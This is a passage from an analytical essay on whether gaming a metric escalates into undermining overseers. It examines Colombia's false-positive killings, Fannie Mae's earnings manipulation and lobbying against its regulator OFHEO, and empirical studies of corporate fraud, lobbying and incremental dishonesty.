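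Acemoglu and colleagues report cases in which officers worked to corrupt or block the courts, and they note that weak courts may be unable to stop witnesses from being threatened or even murdered. These cases are direct evidence of interference and make the statistical result more believable, but they don't show how common interference was, or whether colonels did more of it than generals.

The study also doesn't test for a threshold. Its regressions estimate an average difference between municipalities with more and fewer colonels, which would look much the same whether every colonel interfered slightly or a few interfered a lot. A better test would use records of threats against prosecutors and judges, and data on how close each commander was to promotion. If the threshold idea is right, officers with little at stake would make almost no threats, even where they were faking many kills.

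Truth commissions elsewhere in Latin America have described something similar on a larger scale. Guatemala's commission concluded that the courts, already absent from large parts of the country, became even weaker when judges submitted to the demands of the military's security policy. But a whole regime did this during a civil war, and it would be hard to blame it on officers who wanted better numbers.

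### Incentives, character and promotion

The Colombian study best fits the reading of "gaming escalates" in which one incentive encourages both gaming and attacks on overseers. It can't show whether the same officers moved from gaming to attacks. The database records where each murder happened but not which brigade committed it. Also, only 13 of the 158 officers in the data commanded a brigade both as a colonel and as a general, which is too few to show whether officers behaved differently after promotion.

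Acemoglu and colleagues found that a municipality's characteristics, including the state of its courts and the level of conflict, explained very little about where colonels served. This makes it less likely that the results arose because the army sent colonels to lawless places, where soldiers would have killed civilians and intimidated judges anyway. The main exception to the finding is the army's 18 mobile brigades, which always have colonels in charge and operate in difficult areas. But false kills also increased under colonels who led ordinary brigades.

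Promotion makes the case harder to classify. One captain asked judges to investigate a general who, he said, had been responsible for scores of false positives as a colonel, with the sole aim of gathering enough "statistics" to become a general. If that's true, the general wanted higher command from the beginning and gamed the body count to get it, rather than developing a taste for power after he had learned to game the count. Any system that rewards people with promotion will attract some who already want power.

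A promoted officer can also end up setting the targets. According to Semana's *JEP envió a Mario Montoya y a dos generales (r)*, the tribunal found that Montoya promoted numerical targets, rankings and rewards for kills, and kept up the pressure although he knew of allegations that soldiers were executing people. Montoya doesn't accept responsibility, and the tribunal hasn't tried him. A leaked US embassy memo suggested that he had started the practice of false positives as a brigade commander in 2002 and 2003. If that were true, he would have gamed a score and then risen to set the rules for it. But the practice had existed for years by then, and the memo's claim is second-hand, which makes it poor evidence for such a serious accusation.

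The army also had its own overseer, the inspector general. The tribunal says that Carlos Orlando Quiroga Ferreira, one of the ten generals and a former holder of that post, didn't properly use its powers to stop the murders. Even if that finding stands, it doesn't establish whether anyone had co-opted him or he was merely unwilling to investigate.

### How the murders stopped

In 2008 the press reported that soldiers had abducted and murdered 22 men from Soacha, a town on the edge of Bogotá. The government then rewrote the 2005 directive, dismissed senior officers and created a special unit of prosecutors to investigate such killings. False positives fell to slightly below where they had been before the rewards began.

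The rewards ended at about the same time as scrutiny increased, so it isn't possible to tell which did more to stop the murders. The army lost little from the change, as far as the data show. While the rewards were in place, guerrilla and paramilitary attacks fell no faster where colonels were in charge than elsewhere, and the government launched fewer attacks of its own there.

Most of the pressure that ended the rewards came from outside the areas where the murders happened. A brigade commander might be able to frighten a local prosecutor or have a witness killed, but he had much less influence over national newspapers, the Catholic Church or the United Nations. In the model, weakening the local court raised α only while nobody else was scrutinizing the killings.

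## Fannie Mae's earnings targets and its campaign against its regulator

Unlike the Colombian brigade commanders, the American mortgage company Fannie Mae had most of its influence at the national level, in Congress, which voted every year on the budget of the company's regulator.

Private shareholders owned Fannie Mae, but Congress had chartered it to make home loans easier to get. It bought mortgages from lenders and either kept them or packaged them into securities for investors. Congress created its regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), in 1992 to keep Fannie Mae and a similar company, Freddie Mac, financially sound. In 2003 OFHEO began a special examination of Fannie Mae. Most of this section comes from OFHEO's *Report of the Special Examination of Fannie Mae* (2006), so the main account of Fannie Mae's campaign against OFHEO is OFHEO's own.

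### Hitting $3.23 a share

Annual bonuses at Fannie Mae depended on earnings per share, which is profit divided by the number of shares. Each year, senior executives got no bonus if earnings per share fell below a set minimum, and their bonuses stopped growing once it passed a set maximum. For 1998 the maximum was $3.23.

In the second half of 1998, interest rates fell and many homeowners paid off their mortgages early. This hurt Fannie Mae's profits because of the way it had to account for the price of a mortgage. Suppose it pays $102 for a loan with $100 left to repay, and expects the loan to last ten years. It charges the extra $2 against its profits gradually, at 20 cents a year. Two years later rates have fallen, and the loan now looks likely to last only five years in all. The charge should have been 40 cents a year from the start, so the company has to charge another 40 cents at once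 to catch up. (The real rules spread the cost less evenly than this.)

Fannie Mae's catch-up charge for 1998 was about $440 million across all its mortgages. Recording all of it would have pushed earnings below the minimum for bonuses. After the year ended, the controller's staff worked out three alternatives, each of which would keep earnings high enough for maximum bonuses. Franklin Raines, the new chief executive, chaired the meeting where executives chose among them. They recorded $240 million and left out the other $200 million.

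They were still short of the $3.23 target, so they brought forward tax credits planned for 1999, worth nearly $109 million after tax. For the final adjustment, they used an account that held $22.5 million. According to OFHEO's *Notice of Charges* (2006), they should have counted all of it as income, but they counted only $3.9 million, which took them exactly to the target.

They had good reason to leave the other $18.6 million where it was, because profit above the cap earned no extra bonus that year but could help them reach a later target. Suppose the maximum bonus requires earnings of $3.20 a share in each of two years, and the company earns $3.30 in the first and $3.10 in the second. Executives get the maximum once if the accounts are honest, and twice if they move ten cents a share from the first year to the second.

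Fannie Mae also wanted its earnings to look steady, because investors charge more to lend to a company with volatile earnings (Jickling 2006, *Accounting Problems at Fannie Mae*). An unusually good year could also make earnings look volatile.

Executives also adjusted real transactions to get the profit figure they wanted. In September 2003 the chief financial officer, Timothy Howard, wrote that buying back $400 million of the company's debt would make the quarter's earnings miss Raines's preferred number. He suggested $350 million instead, and the controller agreed. OFHEO found no sign in the emails that either had considered how much debt it made business sense to buy back.

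### What OFHEO found for 1998 to 2004

In 1999 Raines promised to double earnings per share to $6.46 by 2003, and the board offered every employee stock options if the company succeeded. The annual bonus pool grew from $8.5 million in 1993 to $65.1 million in 2003. From 1996 to 2003, earnings were always at or near the figure that triggered the maximum bonus.

OFHEO estimated in May 2006 that Fannie Mae had overstated its income and capital by $10.6 billion. Raines had received more than $90 million between 1998 and 2003, and over $52 million of that was directly tied to earnings targets.

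When Fannie Mae corrected its accounts in December 2006, the correction reduced its earnings by a net $6.3 billion. Jickling reports that the largest item was $7.9 billion in unreported losses on derivatives, the contracts the company used to protect itself against changes in interest rates. Neither figure measures how much the gaming added to anyone's bonus. A good part of the correction may have had little to do with bonuses, because from 2001 they depended on a measure of earnings that Fannie Mae had designed itself and that left out some of the swings in the value of derivatives.

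The corrected accounts show that Fannie Mae beat its earnings target of $6.46 per share in 2003, as OFHEO acknowledged when it charged the executives. So the executives might have earned some of their target-related pay with honest accounts. The corrected accounts also show that the company had less capital than the rules required throughout 2002 and 2003.

The evidence that bonuses drove the accounting is strongest for 1998. Fannie Mae's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to conduct an investigation led by Warren Rudman, a former senator. The firm found that the only plausible explanation for leaving out the $200 million was the wish to reach the bonus target. The board had reasons to blame executives who had already left, but the lawyers said the board put no limits on their inquiry.

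### The auditors inside the company

OFHEO's acting director, James Lockhart, said in the press release *Fannie Mae Façade* (2006) that Fannie Mae's managers had "co-opted their internal auditors" and "stonewalled OFHEO".

The internal auditors were employees, so their bosses could co-opt them through ordinary decisions about jobs and pay. Executives chose the company's controller, Sampath Rajappa, to run the audit office, so for a year he was in effect auditing his own work. They tied his pay to earnings per share, the number he was supposed to check. In 2000 he told his staff that they must have "6.46 branded in your brains", and reminded them how much of their own money depended on it. In March 2004 Howard ordered him not to communicate directly with the board's audit committee.

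In September 2003 Michelle Skinner, a former director in securities accounting, told the chief operating officer, Daniel Mudd, that a description of Freddie Mac's recent accounting scandal sounded familiar. Rajappa looked into her concerns and found that most of them were valid. The company's general counsel disregarded his analysis and drafted a reply to staff saying the accounting was proper. Rajappa had a chance to comment on the draft but suggested only editorial changes.

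The outside auditor, KPMG, challenged the choice to record only $240 million for 1998 and said that Fannie Mae should record the full $440 million. It noted the difference, but went on approving the company's accounts. (Fannie Mae paid KPMG's fees, as the plants in Gujarat paid their auditors.)

The board also received information through the executives it was supposed to supervise. In June 2003 Mudd wrote that the chairman's office should review anything, written or spoken, that managers passed to directors. The head of the audit committee later called this "shocking". Mudd told OFHEO that he had meant the rule only for the head of human resources, and that a director had asked for it.

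### Keeping the regulator small

Fannie Mae had been working to limit OFHEO since before the agency existed. The 1992 law that created OFHEO also weakened its powers and made its budget depend on an annual vote in Congress, and OFHEO regarded these provisions as a victory for Fannie Mae. In January 2000 William Maloni wrote Raines a memo listing the political help he wanted, which included "keeping OFHEO in the appropriations process", and so dependent on that vote. OFHEO thought the aim was to leave the agency so short of money and expertise that Fannie Mae would essentially regulate itself.

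The company's lawyers routinely argued that OFHEO had no authority to do what it proposed. In 1997 they complained that OFHEO's staff had publicly discussed research based on Fannie Mae's data. They also objected to its hiring outside consultants. When OFHEO gave Congress figures on executive pay, the company suggested that its members could face criminal penalties for publishing them. In 2004 one of the company's lawyers recommended suing OFHEO for seeking action from Congress.

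Fannie Mae also tried to set other agencies against OFHEO. In 2001 a lawyer for the company asked whether the housing department could help it fight a proposed rule on capital. During the special examination, executives turned to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees company accounts, and argued that OFHEO should not be judging Fannie Mae's accounting. But in December 2004 the SEC agreed with OFHEO about the accounting and told Fannie Mae to correct its results. Raines and Howard soon lost their jobs.

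### Getting the regulator investigated

In April 2004 the housing department's inspector general received a letter from Congress requesting an investigation of OFHEO, an agency within the department. The main allegation was that OFHEO had leaked confidential information about Fannie Mae during the special examination. OFHEO later found a nearly identical draft of the letter, dated almost two weeks earlier, on Fannie Mae's computers. Duane Duncan, the company's head of government relations, agreed under oath that the investigation had begun at Fannie Mae's request.

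National Mortgage News' *Dump OFHEO Officials, Lawmakers Urge* names Christopher Bond of Missouri as the senator who asked for the investigation. Bond also chaired the subcommittee that handled OFHEO's budget. His spokesman later said Bond's main concern had always been to have a strong regulator.

The inspector general did investigate, so this part of the campaign succeeded. He reported that OFHEO's director, Armando Falcon, had acted within his authority when he released damaging information about Fannie Mae. But according to Asset Securitization Report's *OFHEO in the hot seat*, his report also suggested that OFHEO's examination was politically motivated.

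Fannie Mae wanted the report published, even though it might contain legally restricted information. Duncan already knew much of what was in it, because he had taken detailed notes during a phone call in September, before it was finished. The report eventually appeared on a congressional website for an hour, with the company's encouragement. Fannie Mae obtained a copy and passed it to its directors, stock analysts and congressional staff. Several newspaper stories critical of OFHEO followed.

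Duncan told OFHEO that he thought people "at the highest levels" of the company had expected the report to discredit the examination. This is better evidence of motive than anything that has come out about school lobbying in Atlanta. It isn't conclusive, though, because an executive who believed his accounts were accurate would also have wanted to discredit an examiner who said they were false.

### The budget and the director

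Around the time OFHEO published its first findings, on 17 September 2004, Fannie Mae's lobbyists were trying to add a clause to the agency's next budget that would withhold $10 million until OFHEO had a new director. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Senate Bill Could Force Administration’s Hand on Nomination of OFHEO Director* (2004) reported that month that a Senate panel was using OFHEO's funding to press the Bush administration to appoint one.

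The House and Senate then agreed on a report, attached to the final spending bill, urging the president to take "swift action" to replace Falcon and his deputy, Stephen Blumenthal. But the bill also raised OFHEO's budget by 50 per cent, to $59.2 million. That was an increase of about $20 million, so OFHEO would have had more money than the year before even if Congress had withheld $10 million.

The attempt to change the agency's leadership was little more successful. Congress's appeal to the president wasn't binding, and Falcon's five-year term had already run out, so it is hard to attribute his later departure to the lobbyists. Blumenthal went on to run the agency as acting director. At a hearing in June 2006, Michael Oxley, the chairman of the House Committee on Financial Services, congratulated Falcon for starting the special examination and Blumenthal for completing it (House Committee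 on Financial Services, *OFHEO's Final Report on Fannie Mae*, 2007).

Fannie Mae's lobbyists had more success with conditions on how OFHEO spent its money. They helped write a provision in the previous year's budget that made OFHEO spend at least 60 per cent of its budget on examinations and work to keep the companies sound. OFHEO complained that this would limit its discretion, according to National Mortgage News' *OFHEO Questions Funding Restrictions*. The provision was also the basis for another investigation by the inspector general, who found that OFHEO had complied. Meanwhile, Congress approved an extra $4.5 million to help pay for the examinations of Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, according to National Mortgage News' *OFHEO May Get More for GSE Probes*.

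Members of Congress could have wanted new leadership at OFHEO without wanting to protect Fannie Mae. The agency had missed the accounting irregularities at Freddie Mac, and the report attached to the spending bill criticized it both for this and for its conduct towards Fannie Mae.

### What the executives said, and what they paid

Fannie Mae first responded to OFHEO's findings by saying that the two sides interpreted complicated accounting standards differently. In October 2004 Raines and Howard denied under oath that they had deferred expenses. OFHEO later called their statements inaccurate.

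Raines declined, on his lawyer's advice, to testify at a Senate hearing in June 2006. Senator Robert Bennett objected at the hearing to comparisons between Fannie Mae and Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, pointing out that Fannie Mae was still operating and that nobody had filed criminal charges against its people (Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, *The OFHEO Report of the Special Examination of Fannie Mae*, 2009). Prosecutors never charged Raines or Howard.

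Under the settlements OFHEO announced in May 2006, Fannie Mae paid a $400 million penalty and had to stop growing its mortgage portfolio (OFHEO, 2006). In return, OFHEO took no enforcement action against the company, which neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing.

In December 2006 OFHEO brought charges against Raines, Howard and the controller, Leanne Spencer. They settled in April 2008 without admitting wrongdoing. OFHEO valued the settlements at about $31 million, but the fines were only about $3 million, which insurance covered. Much of the rest was stock options that had become worthless.

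Shareholders also sued the three executives, but in 2012 a federal judge, Richard Leon, ruled for all three without a trial. He found that the evidence against Raines might show negligence, but not an intent to deceive. Fannie Mae and KPMG settled with the shareholders the following year for $153 million.

These rulings undermine OFHEO's claim that the executives deliberately manipulated the accounts, a claim it never had to prove at a hearing of its own. They don't vindicate the accounts, which the SEC had also rejected, or settle whether the lobbying was improper.

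OFHEO had a stake in how people saw the dispute. Its 2006 report called for legislation to give it more power, and Blumenthal, who had overseen much of the work, was one of the two officials Congress had wanted to remove. But OFHEO isn't the only source for the basic facts of the campaign, which also appear in Duncan's testimony, the company's documents and press coverage of the budget. It's less certain who ordered the campaign. Duncan said he took direction at Monday meetings that Raines attended, and OFHEO concluded that senior management knew about the lobbying and supported it.

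### Political power came before the gaming

Fannie Mae looks like a clear case of escalation if the account starts in 1998. Executives manipulated earnings, the audit office stopped being an effective check, and when a regulator finally examined the company closely, lobbyists targeted the regulator's budget and director.

But Fannie Mae already had its political power by then. According to OFHEO, the company became a political force in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and it helped shape its regulator's powers in 1992. OFHEO's detailed evidence of false accounting starts in 1998. Executives had bonus targets by 1991, so they may have gamed earnings earlier, but they had reason to want a weak regulator even without false accounts to hide. The 1992 law let Fannie Mae expand its mortgage portfolio without much interference, which was how it kept its profits growing.

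The company also fought OFHEO over issues unrelated to hiding bad accounts. In 2004 it opposed a rule that would have made Raines give up either the chairmanship or the job of chief executive. That November, Mudd wrote to Raines that Fannie Mae used to "be able to write, or have written, rules that worked for us". Seeking this kind of influence is open-ended power-seeking, since the company could use it on almost any rule that affected it, but it doesn't seem to have grown out of gaming.

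The false accounts may help explain why the lobbying became more aggressive when it did. OFHEO says Fannie Mae's resistance intensified after the special examination began in 2003, and the attempts to discredit the examination and replace Falcon came in 2004. By then the company had more to lose from an effective regulator. Fannie Mae seems to have turned its existing lobbying operation to defending the accounts, although it might have fought the examination even if they had been honest.

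Political power probably made the gaming easier, too. Executives left out the $200 million in early 1999, and OFHEO didn't publicly object until 2004. A better-funded regulator might have noticed sooner. Creditors did little to restrain the company either. Richard Shelby, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, pointed out that investors were still eager to buy Fannie Mae's debt after the scandal because they believed the government stood behind it.

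Raines's own career shows how much the starting date matters. He was vice chairman of Fannie Mae when Congress passed the 1992 law, he chaired the meeting about the 1998 earnings, and he attended the meetings that directed the lobbying in 2004. A researcher who followed him from 1998 would see gaming and then an attack on an overseer. One who started in 1991 would see a company with great political influence whose executives later gamed its earnings. (Whether companies with false accounts generally lobby more than others is a matter for larger samples.)

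### How the 2008 reform changed the funding

OFHEO funded itself with fees it charged Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but Congress had to approve the amount every year. Lobbyists could therefore try to use each spending bill to cut the regulator's budget or attach conditions to it.

In 2005 the House passed a bill to replace OFHEO with a new agency. According to the Congressional Record (2005), the agency would charge annual fees to the companies it regulated, and its budget, unlike OFHEO's, would not need Congress's yearly approval. The bill stalled in the Senate. In July 2008, during the housing crisis, Congress created such an agency, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, and funded it the same way. The companies still pay for their own regulation, but they can't use the annual spending bill to bargain over how much they pay.

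In making the change, Congress gave up an easy way to discipline a regulator that abuses its power, which is what Bond accused Falcon of doing. The new arrangement also never faced a campaign like the one Fannie Mae had waged against its old regulator, because less than six weeks after the law passed, as mortgage losses mounted, the new agency took control of both companies and ordered them to stop lobbying.

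## Large-sample evidence on how often gaming goes further

Most of the cases so far came to light as scandals, which makes them a poor guide to how often gaming escalates. Investigators spent months on Atlanta's schools and Fannie Mae's accounts because something had already gone badly wrong there. A company that manipulated one quarter's profits and did not interfere with its regulator would probably never have attracted that much attention.

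Suppose that 1,000 companies falsify their accounts and that 100 of them also act against an overseer, so the true rate of escalation is 10 per cent. Investigators catch 5 per cent of the 900 that only falsify. The apparent rate of escalation then depends on whether attacking an overseer makes a company easier or harder to catch.

| Effect of attacking an overseer | Ordinary gamers caught | Escalators caught | Apparent rate of escalation |
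|---|---|---|---|
| Draws attention | 45 of 900 | 50 of 100 | 53% |
| Hides the fraud | 45 of 900 | 1 of 100 | 2% |

Either effect is plausible. A fight with a regulator creates witnesses and news stories, but a successful fight removes the people who would have exposed the fraud.

Regulators also choose which companies to investigate. *Everlasting Fraud* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) models a regulator who does most good by investigating the companies whose accounts mislead investors most. Less fraudulent companies can then exaggerate more, because the regulator is occupied with the others. When Fang and colleagues fitted the model to data from 1999 to 2017, the chance of detection in any quarter was about 0.7 per cent for the third of companies that investors were least uncertain about, and about 0.9 per cent for the rest. At a constant 0.9 per cent a quarter, a company would have about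 a one in six chance of detection over five years.

In this model, gaming can encourage more gaming. As false reports accumulate, investors trust the old ones less and give more attention to the next one, so the manager gains more by inflating it. But the regulator is honest and the manager cannot influence her. The model therefore explains why lies grow and why fraud never dies out, even though no one in it gains power over an overseer.

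### Lobbying by companies that committed fraud

Researchers have mostly studied lobbying because nobody keeps a register of attacks on overseers, whereas a 1995 law requires American companies to disclose how much they spend on lobbying.

Yu and Yu (2011), in *Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection*, looked at large corporate frauds that came to light between 1998 and 2004. Fraudulent companies spent 77 per cent more on lobbying than other companies, and 29 per cent more during their frauds than at other times. Fraudulent companies that lobbied evaded detection for 117 days longer than those that didn't, and regulators were 38 per cent less likely to be the ones who caught them.

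Details in Yu and Yu's 2008 working paper make some of these figures look like weaker evidence, and one like stronger evidence, that companies with false accounts routinely turn to political influence.

The 77 per cent figure is the least informative, because large companies lobby more whether or not they commit fraud. Among companies that lobbied, fraudulent ones spent an average of $3.48 million a year and the others $1.97 million. This difference fell from about $1.5 million to about $460,000 when Yu and Yu compared companies of similar size and market valuation in the same industry.

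Detection took 711 days for companies that lobbied and 594 days for those that didn't, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Here, allowing for company size strengthens the result, because larger companies tended to get caught sooner. Compared with similar companies in the same industry, companies that lobbied went undetected for about 300 days longer.

The 38 per cent figure depends on very few cases. Regulators were the first to detect about 8 of the 68 frauds at companies that lobbied and about 26 of the 137 at companies that didn't. Five more detections in the first group would have erased the difference.

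The 29 per cent increase is the study's best evidence of escalation, because it compares companies with themselves. The 57 fraudulent companies in this part of the study spent an average of $1.61 million a year on lobbying outside their frauds and $2.08 million during them. Large companies that always lobby heavily can't explain the increase, but companies growing during their frauds could. Yu and Yu also counted lobbying as zero in any year for which they had no record. If some companies collapsed after exposure and stopped filing reports, this would make spending outside the frauds look too low.

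They also estimated the hazard rate, which is the chance that someone detects a fraud at a given moment if nobody has detected it yet:

hazard rate at time *t* = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the baseline rate, each *x* is a characteristic of the company, such as its size or whether it lobbies, and each β is the effect of that characteristic. If β for lobbying were −0.5, a company that lobbied would be about 61 per cent as likely to get caught at any moment as an otherwise identical company that didn't, since exp(−0.5) is about 0.61. Yu and Yu found that β for lobbying was negative.

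But every company in the sample was eventually caught, so the study can show only that lobbying companies were caught later. If lobbying protected some companies for good, their frauds are missing from the data and the true effect is larger. Yu and Yu acknowledge this gap but think it matters less for their sample, because lawyers and the public watch large companies closely and every company they studied had at least $750 million in assets.

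Two-thirds of the 205 frauds took place at companies with no recorded lobbying, although all of them were large enough to afford it. Some may have lobbied through trade associations, which the data leave out, or pressured their auditors instead. Still, most large companies with serious frauds to hide don't seem to have lobbied directly, which is the most obvious legal way to influence their overseers.

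Yu and Yu also couldn't tell what the money was for, because companies had to list the subjects they lobbied on but not how much they spent on each. A company with false accounts might have spent the extra money lobbying on a tax bill.

If the lobbying was meant to delay detection, it was financially worthwhile even for people who didn't want power. Fraudulent companies that lobbied lost an average of $4.45 billion in market value on the day their fraud was revealed. Yu and Yu estimate that delaying that loss by 90 days was worth about $41 million at a 4 per cent interest rate, while the lobbying cost about $4.3 million over a two-year fraud. The delay also gave executives and directors longer to sell their own shares. They sold an average of $440 million worth during the fraud at companies that lobbied, compared with $117 million at companies that didn't.

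### What companies do when the SEC investigates

Companies under investigation are a better place to look for escalation because they have an immediate reason to worry about an overseer. In *Lobbying Against Enforcement*, Steel studied almost two decades of SEC investigations, including records he obtained through a freedom of information request. About half of the investigations involved companies that lobbied, more than double the share of companies in general that lobby. Being investigated led these companies to increase their lobbying by about 32 per cent.

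Steel got this estimate using difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in lobbying at companies that came under investigation with the change over the same period at companies that didn't. Suppose both groups start out spending $1 million a year. After the investigations begin, the investigated companies spend $1.45 million and the others $1.10 million. Spending at the investigated companies would probably have risen by 10 per cent anyway, as it did at the others, so the investigations raised it from $1.10 million to $1.45 million, or by about 32 per cent.

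This comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, and they might not have. A company that expands quickly into a risky business could attract the SEC's attention and hire lobbyists for the same reason, and its lobbying would then have increased even if the SEC had taken no interest.

To deal with this problem, Steel also used instrumental variables. An instrument is something that changes a company's chance of being investigated but has no other connection to its lobbying. One of his instruments comes from the SEC's habit of investigating many companies in an industry together, in what it calls a sweep. Suppose a sweep raises a company's chance of investigation by 10 percentage points, and that average lobbying in the industry rises by 3 per cent. If the sweep affects lobbying only through investigations, then:

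effect of an investigation = 3% ÷ 0.10 = 30%

The other instrument is the backlog of investigations in each region. An office with a large backlog presumably has less time for new cases, for reasons largely unrelated to any particular company.

Steel reports that the result holds up with both instruments, which makes it less likely that something the investigated companies had in common explains it. Neither instrument is perfect, though. A sweep might lead companies across an industry, including ones the SEC never investigates, to lobby against stricter rules. A regional slump could increase the local office's caseload and also give companies other reasons to want help from Washington.

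Companies also seem to have aimed their campaign contributions more carefully. They can't give corporate money directly to federal candidates, so they set up political action committees (PACs), which collect contributions from employees. During investigations, PACs gave more to incumbents, committee leaders and members of the majority party. Their total giving may have risen too, but Steel considers that evidence weaker.

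This is good evidence that companies respond to an overseer by seeking political help. It's much less informative about gaming, because an investigation isn't proof of guilt. An innocent company also has reason to hire lobbyists when the SEC investigates it, and may need them more urgently because it has no wrongdoing to settle. Steel's estimate also covers companies that were already politically active, so it shows them making more use of the influence they had, as Fannie Mae did, rather than acquiring influence for the first time.

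The 32 per cent figure comes from Steel's 2024 summary of a working paper. The paper is forthcoming in the Yale Journal on Regulation, according to ECGI's corporate governance podcast *Politics in Corporations*, and its final figures could differ.

### Spending that is harder to see

Public accusations of fraud seem to change how companies seek influence more than how much they spend on it. Paparcuri (2021), in *Firm Misconduct and the Structure of Political Spending*, used political spending from 2001 to 2016 to compare companies that shareholders had sued for fraud with politically active companies that hadn't faced such a lawsuit. She found no change in the sued companies' total political spending, but they gave less through PACs and spent more on lobbying.

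PAC reports name the politicians who receive the money, but lobbying reports name only the body lobbied, such as the Senate. The accused companies also relied more on outside lobbyists and subsidiaries, and they voluntarily disclosed less about their political spending. They may have been hiding their influence, or politicians may have refused to be seen taking their money. Paparcuri cites evidence that politicians on the committees overseeing the SEC were more likely to lose their seats when the SEC was investigating a company in their district.

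Her results seem to conflict with those of Yu and Yu, who say that companies cut their lobbying once a fraud is over. But Yu and Yu's regression estimated a single number for both the rise when a fraud begins and the fall when it ends, so it can't show that both happened. The rise might account for most of the result.

It's harder to tell whether political spending works. Paparcuri describes a 2014 study by Maria Correia, which found that companies with long-standing political contributions were less likely to face SEC enforcement and received lighter penalties when they did. That could be because politicians protected them, or because companies that build relationships in Washington also have better lawyers.

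A more innocent explanation, described in research on American banks published by the Cato Institute, is that lobbying gives regulators useful information. A bank knows more about its own loans than its regulator does, so lobbying can help the regulator avoid punishing a sound bank by mistake. If this theory is right, banks that lobby should face fewer penalties and also perform better than banks that don't.

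This could explain some of what Steel found, since some of the companies he studied may have been innocent. It doesn't explain the delay in detection that Yu and Yu found nearly as well. The companies they studied had settled fraud lawsuits for at least $2.5 million each, and giving a regulator accurate information about a fraud ought to end it sooner.

### Growing to look successful

Companies that misreport their profits also take on more workers and equipment than they need. Kedia and Philippon (2009) argue in *The Economics of Fraudulent Accounting* that these companies do so to pass as successful. Suppose a struggling retailer reports the same profits as a thriving competitor that is opening 20 shops a year. Investors will wonder why the retailer isn't opening any. To keep its reported profits believable, it opens shops too, even though they will lose money.

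Kedia and Philippon used a government audit office's 2002 list of 919 corrections to published accounts, made by 845 companies. While the accounts were suspect, these companies hired and invested more than their real condition justified, and managers cashed in stock options. After the misreporting came out, the companies cut jobs and got rid of equipment, and their productivity improved.

Gaming did lead these companies to control more resources, which is one of the things people fear about escalation. But the resources helped protect the false score, and the companies gave up many of them once there was no longer a score to protect. That looks like defensive behaviour, although the trouble that follows a scandal might have forced the companies to shrink regardless of what their managers wanted. Kedia and Philippon didn't examine whether companies used their extra size against auditors or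 regulators.

The finding also weakens the best evidence from Yu and Yu. A company that grows to make its false profits believable may lobby more just because it is bigger, so lobbying could rise during a fraud even if nobody was trying to influence an investigation.

### Managers who preferred a quiet life

If people in general wanted power for its own sake, we would expect managers to expand whenever the checks on them loosened. The threat of a hostile takeover is a check on bad management, because an outsider who buys control of a company against its managers' wishes usually replaces them. In the 1980s many American states weakened this check by passing laws that made hostile takeovers harder.

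*Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) used these laws to study what managers do when they have less to fear. The laws applied according to where a company was legally registered, not where it operated, so two factories on the same street could have owners with different levels of protection while facing the same wages, customers and local economy. A difference between two such factories is much easier to attribute to the law than a difference between two states.

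Protected managers paid their workers more, especially office staff. They closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profits fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that "active empire building may not be the norm". Managers seem to have used their freedom to avoid arguments about pay and the unpleasantness of closing plants.

This is the best evidence here against a general drive for power, because individual managers didn't choose their protection and weren't selected for having caused a scandal. But it only shows an average, so a few ambitious managers could have expanded a great deal while most took it easy. The laws also removed only one check on managers, and boards, auditors and lenders were still watching.

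Wanting a quiet life doesn't rule out acquiring power defensively, either. A manager who lobbies for an antitakeover law and then relaxes has weakened an overseer in order to be left alone. Bertrand and Mullainathan measured wages, plants and profits, which wouldn't show whether a manager had put a friend in charge of the audit.

The same economists also studied how weak oversight affects executive pay. A board's compensation committee is supposed to set a chief executive's pay so that he serves the shareholders. Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Do CEOs Set Their Own Pay? The Ones Without Principals Do* compared this view with the idea that chief executives capture the process and in effect pay themselves. One test is whether their pay rises when the company has good luck, such as when the world oil price goes up for an oil company, since a committee has little reason to reward luck. They concluded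 that chief executives without strong oversight do set their own pay. So some weakly supervised managers do take control of the people meant to check them, and in this study they gain money from it.

### Gaming that stayed small

Ordinary gaming rarely makes the news, but economists have documented it in detail where they had good internal records. In *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (2014), Ian Larkin studied salespeople at a large software company who earned a higher commission rate as their quarterly sales increased.

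Suppose the commission rate is 5 per cent on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 10 per cent on anything above that. A saleswoman who closes one $1 million deal in each of two quarters earns $100,000. If she closes both in the same quarter, she earns $150,000. So she offers the second customer a 10 per cent discount to sign early. The discount reduces her commission by $10,000 but still leaves her $40,000 ahead, while the company loses $100,000 on the price and pays her $40,000 more in commission.

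Larkin found that salespeople did time their deals this way, and that the discounts cost the company 6 to 8 per cent of its revenue. His account is about dates and prices, and doesn't involve salespeople trying to take over the office that calculated their commissions.

In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke studied American job-training centres that received awards for placing trainees in work. The centres had some choice about when to report that a trainee had left the programme, and they used it to improve their results. For example, a centre that has already met this year's target can report its unemployed trainees now, when they won't lose it the award, and start next year with fewer of them left to report. This gaming also seems to have done the training some harm.

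In both places people gamed the score for years using only their ordinary discretion over dates. These studies help balance the scandals by showing that gaming can be routine and expensive without any obvious attempt to control an overseer. But Larkin, Courty and Marschke were looking for manipulated dates, and they would probably have missed a sales manager who quietly lobbied for an easier commission plan. Each study also covers only one organization or programme, which is too little to estimate what share of gaming stays small.

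### Whether dishonesty grows by degrees

Company data can't show what happens to a person who starts cheating. Psychologists have studied this in experiments where people can cheat for small amounts of money, and two groups got results in opposite directions.

In *The Slippery Slope* (2015), David Welsh and colleagues gave people several rounds of a task in which they could cheat. For some, the reward for cheating grew gradually, while others went straight to the large reward. People were more likely to cheat for the large reward if they had worked up to it. Welsh and colleagues attribute this to moral disengagement, meaning that people found excuses for each small step and could reuse them for the next.

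In *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), Nils Köbis and colleagues had participants compete for a prize and let them bribe the official who awarded it. Participants were more likely to engage in severe bribery when the opportunity came all at once than when they had to begin with a milder form. This may be because escalating gradually requires several guilty decisions instead of one.

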